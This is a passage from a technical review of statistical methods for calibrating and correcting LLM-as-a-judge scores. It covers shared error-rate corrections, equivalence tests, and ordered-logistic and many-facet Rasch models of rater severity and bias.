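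Before beta calibration, dropping weak judges helped. On JudgeBench, the five most accurate judges together chose the better answer 79.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for all 38. The full panel was also badly overconfident, with a log loss of 1.22, worse than the 0.69 from always forecasting 50%. After beta calibration, the full panel had a lower loss than the smaller panel on all four datasets.

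| Dataset | Pairs | Judges | Log loss, all judges | Log loss, best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The correction seemed to need few labels. Losses fell sharply at about 30 labels, and on RewardBench the full panel reached a loss of 0.01 with 75, while the best five judges needed more than 300. On LLMBar, however, the best ten judges did at least as well as the full panel, which Li attributes to two judges that were right only 41% and 45% of the time. Li recommends keeping weak judges unless their output is often unreadable or their accuracy is reliably below chance.

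These results are probably too good to be true. Beta calibration raised the accuracy of a plain majority vote on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%, although its only input for each pair was the share of votes. For the weighted panel, it left the order of the scores almost unchanged, so it mainly moved the cut-off between the two answers. Moving a cut-off can produce perfect accuracy only if the scores already separate the two kinds of pair perfectly or if nearly all the pairs have the same label.

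Another result suggests that the labels were identical. Without a penalty on its parameters, beta calibration reached a loss of 0.001 on every dataset, the lowest that Li's limits on the probabilities allow. Li attributes this to memorising the calibration set, but memorised labels would produce near-perfect forecasts for new pairs only if those pairs had the same label too. If the better answer was nearly always coded as 1, the correction could learn to forecast 1 every time. The small differences in the table would then show how close each panel came to that constant forecast. Repeating the test with the coding randomised for each pair would show whether the weak judges contributed anything. Until then, the stronger evidence is that dropping them improved accuracy before calibration.

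### Do a judge's error rates depend on the writer?

Jain and colleagues' regression uses the same sensitivity and specificity for a judge across all writers, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Every judge was also a writer, but the regression has no term for judges treating their own comments differently.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Variation in Verification*. They had each of 15 models judge answers from all 15 on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems with known solutions. To make the comparison fair, they measured specificity only on problems that every writer had got wrong at least once. With stronger writers, sensitivity rose slightly and was mostly above 70% throughout, but specificity fell steeply. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

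Weak writers often contradict themselves or make other visible slips, while a strong writer's wrong answer tends to follow consistently from one early mistake. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern with newer judges on harder mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all better at spotting errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than errors by the other two.

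This is a problem for a method that calibrates on older models and then assesses newer ones. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 95%, and its specificity is 68% on the calibration writer but 17% on a new writer. If the new writer's true precision is 80%, the judge accepts 93% of its answers. Correcting with the 68% specificity raises the estimate to 96%, further from the true 80%.

The veto's sensitivity and specificity also seem to have varied among the six writers in the programming study. If its sensitivity of 95.5% and specificity of 30.9% had applied equally to all six, the veto would have overestimated GPT-4's precision by 5.4 points. Its largest error for any writer was only 2.8 points, so it must have rejected a larger share of GPT-4's invalid comments than average, or a larger share of GPT-4's valid ones. The regression's small errors suggest that such differences were modest among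 these writers, whose precisions were mostly similar.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a judge's false acceptance rate should be measured on the errors of the writer under evaluation, not on artificial errors or another model's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, does this for two writers and puts a confidence interval on the difference in Youden's J between them. On biology questions, one judge's J was 0.18 for one writer and 0.53 for the other.

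Such a test needs many invalid comments. Claude 3 Opus wrote 40 and GPT-4 wrote 123, so for a judge with a specificity near 25%, the difference in specificity between the two writers' comments has a standard error of about 8 points. A real difference of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 150 invalid comments from each writer, or more than 2,000 labelled comments each if 7% are invalid.

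## Comparing two models on MMLU-Pro: a correction that reverses the result

Shared calibration uses a judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct another model's scores. A developer with labels for its current model can then assess a challenger using the judge alone, which halves the labelling needed to compare the two. The Rogan-Gladen correction is valid here only if the judge's error rates are the same for both models. Fiedler studied what happens when these rates differ, using algebra, simulations and MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions with known answers.

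### How sharing enlarges a mismatch

Let q₀ and q₁ be the judge's specificity and sensitivity on the model under evaluation, where "positive" again means a correct answer. The judge passes a share p = θJ + 1 − q₀ of that model's answers. If the analyst corrects p with rates q₀* and q₁* from another model, the expected estimate in large samples is

(p + q₀* − 1) / J* = (θJ + q₀* − q₀) / J*

Subtracting the true share θ leaves the error:

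[θ(q₁ − q₁*) + (1 − θ)(q₀* − q₀)] / J*

The expression in square brackets is the extra share of answers the judge passes because its rates differ from the shared ones. Dividing by J* enlarges this share.

Suppose 60% of a new model's answers are correct, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.5 on them. The judge passes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68% of the answers. The shared sensitivity is 0.8 and the shared specificity is 0.7, so J* is 0.5 and the corrected share is (0.68 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.5 = 76%. The correction increases the overestimate from 8 points to 16. Using the model's own rates would have given (0.68 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.3 = 60%.

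Suppose the shared rates come from an older model whose answers are correct 65% of the time. The judge passes 62.5% of them, and the correction returns the true 65%. The new model is 5 points worse, but it leads by 5.5 points on the raw scores and by 11 points on the corrected ones.

Applying the same correction to both models can't change their order, as with the Chatbot Arena win rates. The judge reverses the order by grading the two models unequally, and dividing by J* then makes the false lead larger and more convincing.

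Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that if the labels come from another model, PPI++ is unbiased only when the judge's weight is 1/J, which makes it algebraically the same as the Rogan-Gladen correction. Any method that uses shared error rates to recover the true gap from the judged gap has to divide by J.

### Simulations of a growing mismatch

Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points, with a judge whose sensitivity equalled its specificity. In one set of simulations, J was always 0.05 higher for model B than for model A, while the judge's overall quality varied. With this small mismatch, the shared correction's 95% intervals missed the true gap too often at moderate values of J, and they missed it more often as J fell. PPI++ with separate labels for each model kept coverage close to 95% throughout. The Rogan-Gladen correction with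 separate labels avoided much of the bias but was often too imprecise to be competitive.

In the other set, J was 0.3 for model A and between 0.3 and 0.6 for model B. The raw scores were biased even with no mismatch, because a J that low shrinks the gap between the models' scores. The shared correction became steadily more biased as the mismatch grew. By the time the mismatch reached 0.3, it was more biased than the raw scores and had worse coverage.

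The bias can exceed that of the raw scores much earlier. The table applies the error formula to two models with accuracies of 70% and 75%, a true gap of 5 points. It uses the rates measured on model A, for which J is 0.3.

| J for model B minus J for model A | Raw gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 0.05 | 2.8 points | 9.2 points |
| 0.10 | 4.0 points | 13.3 points |
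| 0.30 | 9.0 points | 30.0 points |

At these accuracies, the correction does worse than no correction once the mismatch exceeds about 0.03. At accuracies near 50%, the mismatch can be larger before this happens, because the extra passes on correct answers and the extra fails on incorrect ones nearly cancel.

### Biology and mathematics

The MMLU-Pro study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler removed the final answer letter from each response and asked two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, whether the remaining reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration, about 240 in biology and 430 in mathematics, and the rest for testing. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma 3 the challenger.

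The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. The first PPI++ row used as many labels as the shared correction, split between the two models. The separate Rogan-Gladen correction and the last row used twice as many.

| Method | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
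| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| PPI++, separate | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| PPI++, separate, twice the labels | +14.2 | +13.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the raw scores put Qwen ahead, and the shared correction roughly doubled or tripled Qwen's apparent lead. With Mistral Large as the judge, the 95% interval for the corrected difference ran from −49.3 to −19.4 points, so an analyst would have been confident that Qwen was better.

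Most of the mismatch was in sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers in the calibration set but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, while its specificity was low for both (0.40 and 0.35). The error formula predicts that applying Qwen's rates to Gemma 3 would lower its estimated accuracy by about 46 points, and the actual estimate was 52 points too low, at 24.4% instead of 76.6%. Gemma 4 was also harsher on Gemma 3's correct answers, so self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own model family, can't explain the result. Part of the mismatch may come from the labels. If Gemma 3 more often reached the right letter through incomplete reasoning, a judge that failed those answers would be counted as wrong.

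Separate calibration removed the false certainty but did not give accurate estimates. With Mistral Large as the judge, the separate Rogan-Gladen interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but made it about three times too large, and three of its four biology intervals excluded the true value. The choice of calibration questions probably contributed. Mistral Large's J for Gemma 3 was only 0.09, so PPI++ gave the judge's grades almost no weight and returned roughly the share of correct answers in the calibration set. Gemma 3 seems to have done better on that set than on the test questions.

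The mathematics results are more worrying in one respect, because the judges' J values didn't clearly indicate a problem. J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the 95% intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. Yet both shared corrections put Qwen ahead with intervals that excluded zero, even though the models were practically tied. Fiedler calculates that, for Mistral Large, the mismatch accounts for 5.4 of the roughly 7 points by which the correction underestimated Gemma 3.

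### Reused error rates for coding and web agents

Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 are small models from 2024 and 2025, and one pair can't show how often sharing a judge's error rates between models fails. Jiapeng Li's *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested this on 20 pairs of successive coding-agent configurations. The agents had tried to fix 250 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, where running a project's tests shows whether a fix works. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol judged the fixes without running them. Li corrected each newer agent's score with the judge's error rates on the older agent, then compared the resulting gap between the two agents with the true gap.

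The correction made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 combinations of judge and agent pair, raising the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points, a factor of 5.2. Some of the increase came from dividing by a small J, which amplifies ordinary noise. In simulations where judges had the same error rates for every agent, the correction still raised the average error by a factor of 1.7, but none of the 200 simulations reached 5.2. With Claude Opus 5.5, a better judge, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points, though it judged only part of the data because of an outage.

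The mismatch also consistently favored stronger agents. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. This matches Zhou and colleagues' finding that specificity fell for strong writers. A new version is usually stronger than the one that supplied the labels, so sharing will tend to overstate the new version's performance.

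A judge's error rates can also depend on an agent's habits. In a customer-service test in the same study, the written policy forbade agents to use a tool and address the customer in the same turn, but the benchmark's scoring ignored this rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke the rule about seven times per successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o broke it about once every two successful conversations. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, often cited the rule when it failed Claude conversations that the benchmark counted as successful. The judge scored GPT-4o 17.8 points above Claude on retail tasks, while the benchmark scored GPT-4o 9.0 points below Claude. The judge was arguably right under the written policy, but error rates measured on GPT-4o's conversations could not correct the judge's scores for Claude.

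A judge's error rates can differ between models even if it treats all answers of a given kind alike. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite data on web agents showing that one judge recognised 84% of successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18% among the longest. The judge's sensitivity is therefore lower for an agent that takes more steps. Lee and colleagues' remedy is to measure the rates separately for short and long answers, but this needs many labels if several features matter. Ameur and colleagues simulated a judge whose errors depended on length, task type and tool use, which together defined 48 groups. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the evaluated agent's runs fell into groups with at least five labels of each outcome. With 4,800 labels this rose to 80%, but the average error was still 7.7 points. Labelling a random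 12% of the evaluated agent's own runs kept the average error at about 2 points.

Reusing a correction on a new agent sometimes helps. In one test on web agents, *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) fitted corrections on three agents and applied them to a fourth. The Brier score improved by 0.037 for a rule-based checker and by 0.052 for GPT-4o-mini. But improving the probabilities for single runs does not necessarily improve the comparison between agents. On data from the same benchmark, Li found that reusing error rates raised the average error in the estimated gap between two agents from 4.3 to 6.7 points. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of judges for task-oriented agents, reports that the apparent gains from recalibration did not extend beyond the data used to fit it.

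### What J and its difference can detect

Fiedler proposes two checks before anyone trusts a corrected comparison. J should be high enough for both models, and the difference in J between them should be small relative to its uncertainty. Fiedler presents these as warning signs and doesn't set a threshold for either.

Checking J is useful because a low J enlarges any error in the correction. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) also recommends using J to choose judges. In law, another MMLU-Pro subject, Mistral Large's J was below 0.2 for both models. It marked 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's as correct, when only 33% and 31% were. These errors happened to cancel, so the raw gap of 2.5 points was almost exactly right, while the shared correction raised it to 12.6 points, but the low J was a good reason to distrust both figures.

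The difference in J is a weaker check, because J adds two rates whose changes can cancel. Suppose the shared sensitivity and specificity are 0.8 and 0.7, but on the new model they are 0.9 and 0.6. J is 0.5 in both cases, but the judge's pass rate on the new model is 10 points higher than the shared rates predict, whatever that model's accuracy, and the correction turns this into a 20-point error. If both rates instead fall by 0.1, J falls by 0.2, but the error is zero for a model that is right half the time.

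On the engineering questions in Fiedler's study, the interval for Mistral Large's difference in J included zero (−0.245 to 0.038), but its specificity was 15.9 points lower when grading Gemma 3 than when grading Qwen (interval 7.3 to 24.5). The shared correction put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points, when the true gap was 1.2. On the mathematics questions, the interval for Mistral Large's difference in sensitivity also excluded zero. Analysts should therefore test sensitivity and specificity separately. Fiedler recommends reporting both.

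In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose a more direct check: labeling a few of the new model's answers and testing whether the corrected scores match the labels on average. In their benchmark, one correction passed this test for three variants of a chatbot but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose scores it overestimated by 0.31. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows the test can catch a large mismatch between two models' grading, but not how it performs with human labels.

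### Why an interval that includes zero is not enough

An interval that includes zero shows that the data are compatible with equal rates, but they may be just as compatible with a large difference. For mathematics with Mistral Large, the interval for the difference in J ran from −0.253 to 0.016, so J could have been about 0.25 lower for Gemma 3. Fewer labels widen the interval and make it more likely to include zero, so an analyst who treats an interval that includes zero as a pass is most likely to approve sharing when they have the least evidence.

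An equivalence test assumes that a difference is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains, the analyst first states a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The analyst then tests whether the data rule out a difference above the upper margin and, separately, whether they rule out one below the lower margin. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the analyst can conclude that the difference is negligible. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely inside the margin. By this standard, the smallest margin the mathematics data could support is roughly 0.12 in J for Gemma 4 and about 0.23 for Mistral Large.

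*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) shows how to report such a result. Zhang and Yang tested whether giving an old and a new version of a judge the same facts would bring their scores closer together. The estimated effect was 0.060 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. They reported that the equivalence test excluded effects of 0.143 standard deviations or more, rather than reporting only "no effect".

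For shared calibration, the margin m should be based on how much error is acceptable in the comparison. If sensitivity and specificity each stay within m of the shared rates, the corrected share is off by at most m/J*. For example, if J* is 0.5 and a 4-point error is acceptable, the margin should be 2 points on each rate.

The margin should also be in percentage points. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with ratios, using medical classifiers and a margin of 0.80 to 1.25. Sensitivities of 0.75 and 0.90 have a ratio of 0.83, which is inside the margin. But the same classifiers miss 25% and 10% of cases, and the ratio of those rates is 2.5, which is far outside it.

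### What the check costs

The table gives the approximate number of labelled answers per model needed for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test on specificity when the true difference is zero. The numbers are for two models that are each right 75% of the time, a judge with a specificity of 0.7, and a J* of 0.5. Only incorrect answers count toward specificity, so getting one useful label takes four labelled answers on average.

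| Margin | Largest possible error in the corrected share | Labelled answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20 points | 1,400 |
| 5 points | 10 points | 5,800 |
| 2 points | 4 points | 36,000 |

Watson and colleagues found a similar effect of rarity in medicine. Testing whether a classifier's sensitivity was equivalent in two groups required about 600 patients when half had the condition and about 30,700 when 1% did.

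Needing this many labels largely defeats the purpose of sharing. With 5,800 labels, a developer could estimate the new model's accuracy without the judge, with a standard error of 0.6 points. Landesberg and Narayan's check needs fewer labels because it uses correct and incorrect answers together, but it doesn't solve the problem. For the same judge with a sensitivity of 0.8, measuring the corrected score's average error with a standard error of 2 points takes about 1,700 labels, while measuring the model's accuracy with the same precision takes about 470.

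Fiedler notes that developers can use shared calibration for later evaluations once they have shown that it is stable for a particular judge and set of models. Reusing it over many evaluations could make the effort of checking worthwhile, but a model outside that set needs its own check, especially if it is stronger.

For a single comparison, Li recommends using the labels to estimate the difference between the two models directly. The developer draws tasks at random, gets reference labels for both models on each, and applies PPI++. With 80 such tasks from SWE-bench, the judge narrowed the average 95% interval by only about 5%, from 14.9 to 14.2 points. Li also calculates how many tasks need labels for both models to detect a 5-point gap with 80% power on a 300-task benchmark, when the models' outcomes differ on a quarter of the tasks. The developer needs about 217 without a judge and about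 202 with a judge as informative as those for web agents.

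## The UK AI Security Institute's model of graders, and human labels with biases of their own

The corrections described so far measure a judge's bias on labelled cases and then remove it from other scores. A regression can instead estimate the raters' severity and the answers' quality together. It needs only a table of scores in which several raters, human or machine, have marked some of the same answers. The UK AI Security Institute proposed a method of this kind in *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). A later version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Both versions use simulated data, so their examples illustrate the method but don't show how biased real judges are.

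### Latent scores and cutpoints

In the main example, a fictional researcher scores 100 answers from 1 to 10 and has a judge score the same answers. Subtracting one average from the other would assume that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 9 to 10. An ordered-logistic model avoids this assumption by giving each answer a position on a continuous latent scale and estimating the cutpoints that separate adjacent scores.

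In a fuller version of the example, two language models, A and B, have each answered the same 50 questions. The latent score φ is

φ = β₀ + β₁ × rater + β₂ × model

where "rater" is +1 for the judge and −1 for the researcher, and "model" is +1 for A and −1 for B. The gap between the judge and the researcher is therefore 2β₁, and the gap between the models is 2β₂. The chance of a score above j depends on how far φ lies above cⱼ, the cutpoint between j and j + 1:

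P(score above j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(φ − cⱼ)))

In one fit, the cutpoint between 6 and 7 was 3.11. An answer with a latent score of 4 then has a 71% chance of getting at least a 7. If a second rater is one unit more severe, the latent score drops to 3 and the chance falls to 47%.

The same severity on the latent scale lowers the expected score by more points in some parts of the scoring range than in others. With the cutpoints from that fit, one unit of severity lowers an expected score of 6.0 to about 5.3, but an expected score of 9.7 only to about 9.4, because many answers still get a 10.

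In the simulated data, the judge was more severe than the researcher, and model A was better than model B. The 95% credible intervals for both differences excluded zero. A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with the stated probability, if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right.

The regression can also show whether raters disagree systematically or at random. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In one example, alpha was below zero, but it rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues removed each rater's estimated severity and simulated the scores again. Most of the disagreement therefore came from constant differences in severity, which a correction can remove. If alpha had stayed low, correcting for severity would have done little to improve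 individual scores.

### When a difference is small enough to ignore

Dubois and colleagues recommend using a region of practical equivalence to decide whether a difference is negligible. This is a range around zero that plays the same role as the margin in an equivalence test. If the whole credible interval for the difference lies inside the region, the researcher can treat the judge and the human as equivalent. If it lies entirely outside, the difference matters. If it lies partly inside, the data are inconclusive.

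A common default region is 0.1 standard deviations either side of zero, or about 0.18 on the log-odds scale that the model uses. In the example, a shift of 0.18 changes the score of an answer that would get a 6 by about a tenth of a point. A researcher who can tolerate an error of half a point should choose a wider region. The region should also apply to 2β₁, the full gap between judge and human, since β₁ is only half of it.

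One hundred answers are too few for the default region. Even under favourable assumptions, the 95% interval for the gap would extend about 0.48 on either side of the estimate. An interval centred exactly on zero would need roughly 700 answers, each scored by both raters, to fit inside the region. A model that also accounts for differences in quality between individual answers might need fewer.

### Testing whether severity is constant

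The regression above gives each rater one severity for all models. To test this assumption, Dubois and colleagues add an interaction, a separate term for each combination of rater and model:

φ = β₀ + β₁(rater) + β₂ × model + β₃(rater, model)

If severity is constant, the interaction terms do not change the gap between the models. The table gives made-up latent scores for a case where they do.

| Rater | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
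|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Judge | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.9 |

The judge is 0.3 units too severe on model A and 0.8 on model B. Adding the average severity of 0.55 to both scores leaves A 0.25 too high and B 0.25 too low, so A's lead stays at 0.9 when it should be 0.4.

Dubois and colleagues' example has two judges, each from the same family as one of the models. The estimates suggested that each judge favoured its own family, but some of the credible intervals overlapped, so the researchers concluded that they would need more data for firmer evidence. Such interactions are hard to measure. When scores are divided evenly between two raters and two models, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the overall gap between the raters, so measuring it with the same precision takes four times as many answers.

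Two judges' scores alone also can't show which judge is biased. Suppose judge A puts model A 0.6 units further ahead of model B than judge B does. Judge A may favour its own family by 0.6 units, or each judge may favour its own family by 0.3. Human scores for both models can distinguish between these explanations if the humans themselves don't favour either model.

### Self-preference and length preference in real scores

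Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, ran a similar regression on real data. Nine language models answered 596 prompts and then judged all 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. Three trained people also rated each answer. The regression predicts a judge's score from the average human score, with a separate offset and slope for each judge, and adds two bonuses:

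judge's score = offset + slope × human score + self-preference + family preference + error

The self-preference term applies only when a judge scores its own answers, and the family term applies only when it scores answers from another model by the same developer. The equation also includes an adjustment for each quality.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores would predict, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly, mainly when judging whether they were faithful to a source text. The biases were small, but the models' average scores were also close together, with most between 0.90 and 1.0. A gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the self-preference.

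Noise in the human scores may have produced part of this pattern. If the human average captures only some of the real difference in quality, the regression underestimates how good a strong model's answers are and counts the rest as self-preference. For the same reason, a weak model can appear to score itself too harshly. The results were similar when judges from other families supplied the reference scores, which suggests that this noise isn't the whole explanation. Adding a term for each evaluated model, as the Institute does, would further guard against this error, because the regression would then compare the scores a judge gives its own answers with the scores other judges give the same answers.

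Length preference is another bias that varies from answer to answer. For head-to-head comparisons, Dubois and colleagues multiply the difference in length between the two answers by a separate coefficient for each rater. If a rater's coefficient is 0.002 per token (a word or part of a word), being 200 tokens longer adds 0.4 to an answer's log-odds of winning, which raises its chance from 50% to about 60% in an otherwise even match. An offset measured on models that write short answers would then be wrong for a model that writes long ones.

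A judge that gives longer answers higher scores may be grading them correctly. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, the judges scored longer answers higher, but the association effectively disappeared once the regression included the human scores. The human raters therefore tended to favour longer answers too, either because those answers were better or because people and judges share a bias towards length.

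Katoch and colleagues estimated both biases on MT-Bench without a human reference. In an otherwise even match, one standard unit of extra length raises an answer's chance of winning to 54% (a coefficient of 0.163), and coming from the judge's own model family raises it to 60% (a coefficient of 0.411). Without human scores, the length coefficient may include a real difference in quality. The paper describes the comparisons as judged by GPT-4. If GPT-4 was the only judge, we can't tell from the data whether it favours OpenAI's models or those models are better. The paper also gives no confidence interval for the family coefficient.

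### The many-facet Rasch model

Educational testing has long had the same problem, because a student's mark depends partly on who grades the exam. The basic Rasch model, named after the statistician Georg Rasch, makes the chance of a correct answer depend on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The many-facet version, which John Linacre published in 1989, adds the severity of the rater. For an output n, a question or criterion i and a rater r, the log-odds of score k rather than k − 1 are

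ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρᵣ − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the output, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the threshold between scores k − 1 and k. This model compares neighbouring scores, while the Institute's compares all scores above a cutpoint with all those below it.

Suppose a summary has a quality of 1.2, the criterion is accuracy with a difficulty of 0.2, and the possible scores are poor, fair and good. The threshold between poor and fair is −1, and the threshold between fair and good is +1. For a rater with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds of fair over poor are 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the log-odds of good over fair are 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Poor, fair and good therefore have relative weights of 1, e^1.5 = 4.48 and e^(1.5 − 0.5) = 2.72. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the probability of that score.

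| Rater's severity | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 55% | 33% |
| −0.5 | 3% | 37% | 60% |

The same summary is almost twice as likely to be rated good by the lenient rater.

As with a simple offset, the scores alone can't determine the raters' overall severity, because adding 5 to every quality θ and every severity ρ leaves θ − ρ unchanged. The analyst has to fix the zero point, either by a convention, such as setting the average severity to zero, or by anchoring the scale to human raters.

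Suppose three judges' severities are spaced 0.3 units apart. If the analyst sets their average to zero, the severities are −0.3, 0 and 0.3, and the middle judge looks unbiased. If human raters who scored some of the same answers are 0.9 units more lenient than the middle judge, setting the human severity to zero makes the judges' severities 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. Both scales fit the scores equally well and give the same differences between judges, but only the second can be used to correct the judges' scores to the human level.

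The raters' work must also overlap. If two groups of raters score separate sets of answers, and nothing else links the sets, each group's scores have their own arbitrary zero. High scores from one group could then mean either better answers or more lenient raters.

### What poor fit says about a correction

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied the many-facet model to nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech. The models answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. The human scale came from 50,070 comments labelled by 11,143 people. For the main comparison, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulties at their values on the human scale, so that each model's severity was relative to the human raters.

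Their severity parameter is the reverse of severity as used here, because a rater with a high value flags less hate and is therefore lenient. All nine models flagged hate more readily than the median human, so they were severe. The offsets ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.4 to 1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. An offset of 1.27 multiplies the odds of choosing the next, more hateful response by about 3.6.

Subtracting a model's offset would bring its average severity to the human level, but its severity also varied by question. Of the 90 model-question pairs, 30 differed significantly from what a constant offset predicts, while chance would produce about nine even at the study's loosest significance level. All nine models labelled comments as hate speech more readily than their offsets predicted, but they were generally more reluctant than predicted to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence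 or genocide.

About 88% of both humans and models said that one comment about violence against disabled people called for violence. However, 75% of the humans but only one of the nine models said that it called for mass killing. The models flag too much overall, so a constant correction would make them flag less and widen the gap on the mass killing question.

Severity also depended on which group a comment targeted. It differed significantly from a constant offset in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models were stricter than expected on comments about Muslims, and most were more lenient on comments about gay people. After a constant correction, the models would still flag more comments about Muslims and fewer comments about gay people than human raters would.

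Even the average offset depended on the prompt. When MiniMax M2.5 answered the questions one at a time instead of all together, its offset grew from 0.40 to 1.03. Reversing the order of the questions significantly changed how severely four of the nine models graded.

Researchers in the Rasch tradition treat poor fit as information about the raters or the questions, and change those before trusting the scores. Other statisticians extend the model instead. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, criticise the standard version for assuming that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity is the same for every subject. Their model lets severity vary with the subject and with the quality of the subject rated just before.

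Interaction terms describe a changing bias better, but they don't make it easier to correct on new cases. For example, a term for how one judge treats one model's answers gives no correction for a model the judge has never scored. Large interactions are therefore a reason to collect labels for a new model's answers instead of applying the average correction.

### When the human labels need correcting

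Correcting a judge to match human raters gives it the raters' bias. If the human scores are q + b_h and the judge's scores are q + b_j, where q is the true quality and b_h and b_j are the biases, the measured gap is b_j − b_h. Subtracting this gap from the judge's scores leaves q + b_h. If the humans are 0.5 points lenient, a judge that is 1.2 points lenient ends up 0.5 points lenient. An unbiased judge would look 0.5 points too severe, and the correction would make it 0.5 points lenient.

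A many-facet model can adjust human scores for differences between raters before anyone uses them as a reference. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, tried this on 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had released from an earlier study of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 19 sources on seven-point scales for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The sources included language models, human writers and a method that copied the first three sentences of the article.

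Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also relied heavily on the middle of the scale, while most of the others gave many 7s. T5 had the highest raw average of the language models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries.

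Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them. The study's design makes this uncertain. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so each source of summaries should have had a similar mix of lenient and severe raters. If each rater's severity was constant, it would largely cancel out when the sources are compared.

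Some of the change may come from converting scores to a latent scale, which stretches differences near the top score. Even a simpler statistical model with no rater effects moved one of the human-feedback models from third to second among the language models. Differences in how raters used the scale, or in how severely they treated particular sources, could also have contributed.

Another problem is that the 19 sources don't automatically share a zero point. The researchers fitted a separate model for each source because they could not estimate a joint one, so differences between sources can depend partly on how the software sets the scale in each fit. The researchers call their results a proof of concept. The study shows that adjusting human labels can change a ranking, but it had no independent measure of quality to show that the new ranking was better.

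### Bias that all the raters share

A regression estimates severity only from differences between raters, so it cannot detect a bias they all share, and neither can averaging a panel's scores. If every rater gives confident-sounding answers an extra half point, the regression attributes the half point to the answers' quality.

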